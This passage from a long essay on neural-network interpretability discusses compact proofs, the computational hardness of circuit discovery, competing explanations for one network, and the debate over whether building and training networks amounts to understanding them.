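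Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs proves how accurate it is without any knowledge of this mechanism, but a proof that uses part of the mechanism takes much less work. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of trying them all. Attention also produces a weighted average, so if the network correctly picks 50 as the largest number when the smaller numbers are all 10s and when they are all 30s, it must also pick 50 when they are a mixture of 10s and 30s. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

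An even shorter proof uses the whole mechanism. Because the network should give almost no attention to numbers far below the largest, the proof treats them all as one group and assumes that the one that interferes most with the answer is always present.

| Proof | Estimated calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the mechanism | 34 million | 95.3% |
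| Use the whole mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The network is equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything it leaves out, and shorter proofs leave out more. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof and found the same trade-off throughout. But among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that more closely fitted the explanation the proof relied on. In one explanation, for example, attention depends only on a number's size, and the guarantee was better for networks where this was more nearly true.

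Compact proofs test an explanation better than asking people whether it seems clear. A vague explanation doesn't shorten the proof, and a wrong one leads to a poor guarantee. Repeating the network's arithmetic gives a perfect guarantee but saves no work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any step-by-step explanation of a network, however it was found.

The method had difficulty with small errors. Each part of the network did roughly what the explanation claimed, plus a little noise with no apparent pattern. Suppose a hundred parts each add an error of 0.01, positive or negative at random. The errors mostly cancel out, and the total is usually around 0.1. A proof that can't show they cancel out has to allow for a total of 1. In some of the team's proofs, the error the proof had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee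 fell almost to zero.

Engineers face this problem when they stack parts that are each slightly too thick, but they can measure the finished stack. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the noise in a network doesn't build up. If so, someone could understand everything important about a network and still be unable to prove much about it. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would be closer to how engineers treat random variation between parts.

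Compact proofs are still a method for small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two follow-up papers (Wu et al., 2024; Jaburi et al., 2025), but nobody seems to have produced a useful compact proof for an ordinary language model. Gross and colleagues also admit that their proofs didn't teach them anything really new about how their networks worked.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, seek a different guarantee for circuits in image classifiers. Researchers normally check a circuit by comparing it with the full network on a sample of images. Hadad and colleagues use verification software to look for any small change to an image that would make the circuit's output differ from the network's by more than a set amount. If the software shows that there is none, the circuit matches the network to within that amount on every image close to the original.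 They report that circuits found by the usual sampling could stop matching after extremely small changes. Their guarantee covers only images close to the chosen ones, whereas the proofs about the largest number cover every possible input.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

A proof by mechanism requires finding the mechanism first. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible subsets of units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could check them one by one, so a practical search needs a quicker method, if one exists.

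For many kinds of search, there is almost certainly no practical method that always works. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a simple layered network contains a circuit of at most a given size that, by itself, produces the same output as the whole network on one given input. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found a method that stays practical as the problem grows. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

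The proof encodes one of these famous problems as a network. Suppose you want to know whether a crowd contains four people who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues show how to build a network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set its weights so that a circuit of 12 units (four for the people, six for the pairs and the two extra) can do the job only if the crowd contains such a group. A quick method for finding small circuits would therefore also find such groups quickly.

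Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still. A network with 100 on/off inputs has about 10³⁰ input combinations, so even checking a proposed circuit may be impractical. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest doesn't help much, because no practical method can guarantee one within, say, ten units of the smallest unless the common belief about these problems is wrong. An earlier paper, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), reported an even more pessimistic result for a related problem about model nervous systems.

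In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), the same researchers showed that it is also hard to find the smallest set of units whose removal changes the output, or the smallest set whose activations transfer an answer when copied from the run on one input to the run on another. These problems remain hard even for networks with few layers.

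They did find that some of these problems are easy. One can quickly list the units that respond strongly to all inputs of one kind and to none of another. But such units are easily misunderstood, as Jonas and Kording found when they compared the activity of a processor's transistors with the brightness of the screen. One can also quickly find a circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input and contains at least one unit it can't do without, though the rest of the circuit may be useless.

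Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component 1 copies the second input. Components 2 and 3 copy the first input. Components 4 and 5 give 1 if the inputs differ, and component 6 always gives 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components give 1, and 0 otherwise. Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do components 4 and 5, so the output always equals the second input.

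Components 1 to 5 form a circuit of the easily found kind, because they give the right output but fail without component 1. Components 1, 2 and 3 form a smaller circuit, and removing any one of them causes errors, but removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1 giving the right output alone. Someone who tests only one removal at a time can therefore stop at three components and believe that all of them are necessary.

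Many automated methods remove one component at a time. Adolfi and colleagues think this is why such methods often produce circuits that contain useless parts or stop matching the network on new inputs.

### Why the worst case may not apply

These results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no quick method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, but one might still solve the instances that come up in practice. The instances in the proof may be unusual, since their networks encode who knows whom in a crowd, and people don't train networks to do that.

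Training a network is also NP-hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a proof by Blum and Rivest for networks with only two hidden units and one output unit, and cautions that this doesn't mean every practical case is hard. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that training a two-layer network stays hard even if each example consists of only two numbers. Companies nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, because they don't need the best possible weights and can make a network larger and try again if it learns badly.

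The comparison is only partly encouraging, because success is harder to check in a search for a circuit than in training. A network's error rate shows whether training has worked, but a circuit can reproduce the network's output without being the smallest such circuit or explaining what the network does. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. They propose translating some of the hard searches into logic problems for which good software already exists, and they add that others may become easy if some feature of the network stays small.

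Engineers also probably do not want the smallest circuit. In the machine with a spare pump, the smallest working set of parts leaves out the spare, so it would be a bad guide to what happens when the other pump fails. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by training networks whose circuits are easier to find, as OpenAI did with its sparse models.

If the usual belief is correct, the results rule out a quick general method for finding the smallest working circuit in any given network. Adolfi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that being able to observe and alter everything in a network doesn't mean that anyone can get answers about it efficiently.

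### Several explanations for one network

Even an unlimited search might leave more than one explanation. In the six-component network, component 1 gives the right output alone. So does either of components 2 and 3 paired with either of components 4 and 5, because comparing the inputs and then cancelling out the first one leaves the second. The network therefore has five such circuits, none of which contains an unnecessary part. The circuit with only component 1 is the smallest, but the other four are equally part of the network.

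Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to check every possible explanation. A researcher can find a circuit and then work out what it does, or start with a procedure and look for where the network carries it out. Both approaches gave several answers that fitted equally well, with different circuits reproducing the same behaviour and different procedures matching the same network.

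The six-weight network that finds the distance between two numbers illustrates the problem with procedures. If its inputs are always 0 or 1, the first unit gives 1 when only the first input is 1, and the second unit gives 1 when only the second input is 1. The third unit might be adding these two outputs, checking whether at least one of them is 1, or checking whether exactly one of them is 1. The first two units never both give 1, so all three accounts predict the right output for every input, and they still agree if somebody removes a unit.

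An experiment can distinguish the three accounts. Someone could run the network with only the second input on, but set the first unit's activation to 1, the value it has when only the first input is on. Both units are then on, which never happens in normal use, and the network outputs 2, so it is adding. Any of the three accounts is adequate if the inputs will only be ones and zeros, but predicting the output for other inputs, such as 7 and 4, requires the correct one.

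## The dispute over whether building and training a network counts as understanding it

In a May 2026 preprint, Guest and colleagues argue that it is a basic mistake to say nobody understands neural networks. They call this mistake mysterianism, a term for the view that the human mind can't be understood. They write that applying this view to engineered machines is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst".

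According to the preprint's abstract, people know a network's mechanical structure because they designed and built it, and they also know its purpose and the mathematical function it should approximate. The abstract adds that experts understand computational systems, from pendulums to databases, even though every such system sometimes behaves in ways nobody can predict or control. Critics have also quoted the full text as arguing that thousands of units are no more mysterious than one, and that the only thing people don't understand about a network is the data stored in it.

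Much of this is right. The philosopher Chirimuuta also says that networks are not literally black boxes, since their builders know so much about the architecture and how it works. Neither side finds the arithmetic mysterious.

Guest and colleagues also say that "understanding" is not a technical term in these claims, and that people use it to sell AI by mystifying it. Some people may well do so, but others have had reasons to claim that networks are understood. If Anyone Builds It reports that in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Nanda responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm eventually acknowledged that it was. Since a company can profit from either claim, its motives don't help decide which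 is true.

### Unpredictable machines and unexplained ones

The preprint's best example is the double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another. Its equations of motion fit on a few lines, but a tiny difference in starting position soon leads to a completely different swing, so nobody can predict where the lower rod will be a few minutes after its release.

Physicists still understand the double pendulum. They can explain why the forecast fails and answer other questions without one. For example, if somebody releases both rods from rest, their centre of mass will never rise above its starting height, whatever path the rods take, because the pendulum doesn't have enough energy to lift it higher.

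Guest and colleagues are right that a person can understand a machine without being able to predict what it will do. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, understood how it worked but could not predict its moves against Kasparov, because if they could, they would have been able to beat him without it.

A trained network presents almost the opposite problem. Its owner can predict an output perfectly by running a copy of the network on the same input, with the same random seed if it uses one, but can't give a reason for the output or say anything reliable about inputs nobody has tried. An equivalent of the pendulum's height limit would be a statement about what the network can and can't do on any input, worked out without trying them all. Gross and colleagues proved statements like this for networks that find the largest of four numbers, but they needed an account of how the networks find it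 to do so with little computation.

### One unit and many

Logistic regression is an old and well-understood statistical method. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability. A unit in a network does almost the same thing, so Guest and colleagues ask what difference it makes to have thousands of them.

One difference is that several units can do things a single unit can't. Suppose a logistic regression with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b must output yes only when exactly one of two switches is on. Its total must then be positive in those two cases and negative in the other two.

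- If neither switch is on, the total is b. If both are on, it is w₁ + w₂ + b. Both totals must be negative, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be negative.
- If only the first switch is on, the total is w₁ + b. If only the second is on, it is w₂ + b. Both must be positive, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive.

No number is both negative and positive, so no choice of weights will work. But the six-weight network described earlier, which finds the distance between two numbers, does this job with three units. If each input is 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Nobody could discover this by studying a single unit, because it depends on how the units are connected.

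Understanding a network's units is like understanding a processor's transistors. Jonas and Kording knew how a transistor works and had a complete list of the transistors in their processor, but the methods they borrowed from neuroscience did not find its adder. Someone who understands a unit knows what a network is made of, which is real knowledge, but it amounts to a material description.

### The procedure between the goal and the arithmetic

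Critics have answered the preprint using Marr's three levels. They accept that people know a network's goal and its arithmetic, but say people don't know the procedure in between.

The procedure can matter a great deal even when everything else is known. For example, users of an app that helps people with diabetes count carbohydrates know what it is for, and a programmer can inspect its binary code. Neither learns from this whether the app gets its figures from an expert-checked database, or whether it allows for nutrients that interfere with the absorption of others. A doctor would want to know both before recommending the app.

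Knowing the goal also tells us less about a language model than about a car engine. The engine turns the wheels, and it is fairly obvious how turning wheels move a car. A language model produces language, and linguists still disagree about how language works. The 1,860 pages of *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* describe English without trying to explain the mechanisms behind it.

The critics also point out that networks are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough memory and time. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of steps, so it can't repeat a step for as long as a problem requires. But a language model can continue the computation by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. A related theorem is that a large enough network can approximate any reasonable mathematical function as closely as anyone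 likes.

These results answer one claim in the preprint, that networks can provide nothing more than correlations. But they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a particular network is large enough to use them. They also don't show what a trained network actually computes. It could be looking up memorised answers, which is also an algorithm.

The appeal to Turing completeness supports a more limited conclusion. If the same architecture can carry out countless procedures, knowing the architecture isn't enough to know which one a trained network follows. Researchers have to examine the trained network itself, as Zhong and colleagues did when they found that two very similar networks added numbers in different ways.

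A more serious objection to the critics is that they may be assuming too much about the middle level. A traditional chess program has a clear procedure because somebody chose it and wrote it in code. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* argues that the idea of explaining the brain at distinct levels depends on comparing it with things people have engineered, especially the digital computer. People did engineer neural networks, but nobody engineered the middle level of a trained one, so it may not be as clear as a chess program's. Researchers did find a clear procedure in the modular-addition network. In large language models they have found fragments, and nobody knows whether these fit together into an algorithm.

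### Whether only the data is unknown

Guest and colleagues accept that people don't understand everything inside a network. According to the passages critics quote, they think a network, like a database, only holds data, and people don't understand the data because it comes from a complicated world. They say the change since the 1980s is in the amount of data, which grew from 9,000 data points in 1988 to 14 million in the image collection ImageNet by 2018, and to almost everything on the internet by 2025.

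Some odd behaviour does come from the training data. Language models used to rank 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated this in a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gathered statistics on which words and sentences most strongly activated each position in the model, and trained another model to summarise these in English. When Llama got the question wrong, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. 9.11 comes after 9.9 when the numbers are dates or Bible verses. When the researchers suppressed these activations, Llama gave the right answer.

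The mistake came from the training text, as Guest and colleagues might have expected. Everyone already knew that the text contained dates and Bible verses, but the researchers still had to find out what the model was doing with them.

The modular-addition network is a clearer counterexample to the claim that only the data is unknown. Its data came from an addition table, which people understand completely, but nobody knew that the network added numbers by going round circles until Nanda and colleagues worked it out. The network was trained on less than a third of the possible pairs, yet it also gives correct answers for pairs outside that data, which a database of the training entries could not do.

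Guest and colleagues allow that a network may store its data in compressed form, but then people need to understand how the network compresses it. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry copy of the web, gave the example of a text file containing a million examples of arithmetic. The best way to shrink the file is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which would also solve problems that weren't in the file.

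Some networks seem to do something similar. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that when a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples, measures of its internal complexity typically fall, as if it had replaced many memorised examples with something shorter. Researchers can't tell from these measures what that shorter thing is, and can only find out by examining the network's internal workings.

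Language models probably both store many facts and follow procedures, and it can be hard to tell which is responsible for an answer. Suppose a database holds chess positions and the results of the games they came from. If a user asks about a position it doesn't contain, the software tries every sequence of two moves and looks up the resulting positions, without telling the user. The user can't tell how much of the answer came from the records. The developer can because they wrote the search, but nobody wrote whatever a language model uses in its place.

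Ayonrinde and Jaburi think successful networks contain implicit explanations of their data, which is almost the reverse of the database view. At least this part of the dispute is a factual question that people can investigate by experiment, and the answer may differ between networks.

### Two things people may have designed

Guest and colleagues say that "we designed and built" neural networks. "Designed" could refer to the learning system (the architecture, objective and learning rule) or to the procedure that the trained network follows. People designed only the learning system. Similarly, Thompson designed every detail of his selection process but still had to investigate the circuit it produced.

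Lillicrap and Kording take a middle position. They think people can understand the recipe for building and training a network, but doubt that anyone will find a compact account of the network it produces. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, says much the same, and finds it odd that AI researchers are reverse engineering things they made themselves, since people usually reverse engineer a product because its manufacturer won't tell them how it works.

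Understanding of the learning system is real, and people can show it by predicting what will happen. For example, the single unit in the first section gave 1.2 for inputs of 3 and 2, when the right answer was 2.0. Each step of gradient descent multiplies its error by

1 − 2 × step size × (3² + 2² + 1²).

The 3 and the 2 are the inputs, and the 1 is for the bias. With a step size of 0.01, this comes to 0.72, so the error shrinks. With a step size of 0.1, it comes to −1.8, so the unit overshoots to 3.44 and the error grows. The next step takes the sum to −0.59, which the unit replaces with zero. A small change in any weight then no longer affects the output, so training on this example has no further effect. Anyone who knows the learning rule can work this out beforehand. If they later find units that always output zero, they have good reason to suspect the step size.

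The four tests of understanding therefore give different results for a learning system and for the procedure a large language model has learned.

| Test | Learning system | Learned procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer what-if questions | Often possible, as with the step size | Sometimes possible, as when researchers swap one concept for another |
| Locate a fault | Often possible, as with stuck units | Possible in a few cases, such as 9.11 and 9.9 |
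| Replace a part | Routine, followed by retraining | Hardly attempted |
| Build a working variant | Routine | Little beyond retraining |

The left-hand column shouldn't look too impressive, though, because many improvements to learning systems come from trial and error. *SwiGLU* is an operation in the layers of some networks, in which one set of numbers controls how much of another gets through. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that SwiGLU's inventors found it by a kind of blind testing. The inventors wrote, "We offer no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work". Their knowledge resembles Rocketdyne's knowledge of the F-1's injector.

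Researchers can predict some effects of changing an architecture much more reliably. The standard form of attention compares every position in a text with every other position, so researchers can tell from the design, without running the network, that a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

A company that exactly repeated the training of a large model would only have a second copy of the same weights. This counts against the view, held by some people, that the real problem is reproducibility, since few organisations could afford to repeat the training.

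### Whether people are looking for the wrong parts

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, argued in Communications of the ACM that people expect the wrong kind of explanation. They look inside a network that recognises dogs for units that stand for a wet nose, ears or fur, and are puzzled when they find none. Hill questions why such units should be there, since people may recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head without realising it. Hill also points out that Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and that nobody would expect to find units for those.

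Hill concludes that people know exactly how deep learning works, and that a network is a "white box" whose contents don't fit human concepts. The warning about concepts is a good one, because an engineer who accepted only explanations that mentioned noses would never understand a network that recognises dogs in some other way.

But an explanation doesn't have to use the concepts people started with. Researchers could describe a network that adds whole numbers by going round several circles at once, predict its mistakes and replace its parts, even though hardly anyone adds that way. Hill's argument gives no reason to stop looking for descriptions like this. Hill also mentions, as further evidence that image classifiers don't share human concepts, that they often rely on accidental associations between a subject and its background. These associations are faults to anyone who has to use the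 classifier, and knowing exactly how deep learning works in general isn't enough to find them.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, say that such a user needs something close to a design description of the structure that emerges during training, which they call the network's functional organisation. They think researchers should investigate sufficiently complex networks as biologists investigate organisms, rather than treating them merely as technical artefacts.

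One of their examples is the image model CLIP, which researchers trained to match pictures with text from the internet. When somebody stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of an image could show that the label mattered, but not why it outweighed the apple itself. Researchers then found units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to written words for it. This makes the mistake easy to explain and lets people predict it for other labels.

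Their main example of what investigation can reveal is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, published by Chris Olah and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*. The researchers generated artificial images that activated each unit as strongly as possible, and used these to sort the units in the first five layers of one kind into families. Some units seemed to detect curves. They traced these units' connections backwards and found that earlier units detected simpler patterns, which later ones combined into lines and then into curves.

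The units might instead have been recognising a few particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The units responded to all of them. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by choosing its weights by hand, based on what the team had learned, and it behaved very much like the original on the same images.

The hand-built detector is much stronger evidence than the images, because the researcher had to know how the parts fit together to set the weights. It nearly passes the last two tests of understanding. The circuit uses more than 50,000 weights, but Olah and colleagues could describe what it does in a few English sentences. Curves turned out to be a familiar concept, despite Hill's warning, but the researchers had tested whether it fitted.

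Kästner and Crook also appeal to the EU's AI Act, which says that a person overseeing a high-risk system should properly understand its capacities and limitations. Somebody could learn a good deal about both from tests alone. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody can test every possible input, and that a system may fail on new ones. They are probably right that knowledge of the functional organisation would help, but curve detection is a small part of what InceptionV1 does, and InceptionV1 is much simpler than a language model.

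### Deep Blue and the trouble with labels

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book behind If Anyone Builds It, set a much higher standard for understanding. They claim that Deep Blue's engineers knew what every number in their program meant and could have predicted with some confidence what changing a number would do.

An ordinary chess program illustrates their point. Suppose the program values a knight at 3 points and a rook at 5, and somebody raises the knight to 6. Anyone who knows what the numbers mean can predict, before running the program, that it will start to give up rooks for knights, but nobody can predict how a language model's behavior would change if one of its weights went from 0.548 to 0.6.

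But a programmer who knows what the 3 stands for may not know whether 3.2 would win more games, and would have to play some to find out. Explaining a particular move is even harder, since a chess program may choose it after comparing an enormous number of positions. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is most plausible if it means that somebody had written a definition for every number.

A definition can also be wrong. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that people overestimate how well they understand hand-built models because the parts have names. In his example, a small diagram shows the season affecting rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but if you replace each name with a random string of letters, you can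 no longer tell what the model is about, even though the mathematics stays the same. With different names, much the same model could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

A programmer who names a variable "tree" still has to check that it represents trees, and Wentworth thinks this is the same problem as finding out what a unit in a network represents. Apollo 6 had a problem of this kind. Somebody had crossed the wires to two engines' valves, and correct labels on the wires would not have revealed the mistake.

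A commenter on Wentworth's essay reasonably objected to its title, arguing that a hand-built model with five unlabelled numbers is easier to understand than a network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but that neither is easier if both need billions. Names are also more useful than Wentworth suggests, because other people can use them to work out what to check. An engineer who suspected the wires on Apollo 6 could look up which valve each one was supposed to control, whereas someone who suspects a weight in a network has no intended function to compare it with.

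### Weights and compiled programs

The weakest part of the comparison with a rocket is the analogy between a network's weights and a rocket's atoms. Nearly everything about the individual atoms could be different without affecting the flight, but replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the network useless.

A list of weights is like a compiled program. Both determine behaviour exactly and can be copied perfectly, but both are almost unreadable. A company that has lost the source code of its payroll program can still pay its staff, but it would have to hire somebody to find out how the program calculates overtime.

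That person would have some advantages over a researcher studying a trained network. A programmer wrote the part that calculates overtime, and compilers often leave such a part as a separate block of instructions. The code may also contain readable text, such as error messages. Nobody divided the network into parts with separate jobs, so the researcher can't assume that it has any.

The researcher has other advantages, though. A small change to a weight usually has a small effect, as when the six-weight network's answer went from 3 to 3.04, whereas changing one bit of a compiled program can turn one instruction into another and crash the program. Training also relies on a method for calculating how each weight affects the loss, and researchers can use the same method to calculate how each weight affects any particular output.

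Even a list of weights contains some details that don't matter. For example, the order of the units in a layer usually doesn't matter, as long as each unit keeps its connections. The modular-addition network's main layer has 512 units, so there are more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways to order them without changing what the network does.

In many networks, the size of a weight can also be partly arbitrary. In the six-weight network, the first unit's weights are 1 and −1, and the third unit multiplies the first unit's output by 1. Changing the first two weights to 2 and −2, and the third unit's weight on that output to 0.5, alters half of the network's weights but leaves the answer the same for every pair of inputs. For inputs of 7 and 4, for example, the first unit now gives 6, the third unit halves it, and the answer is still 3.
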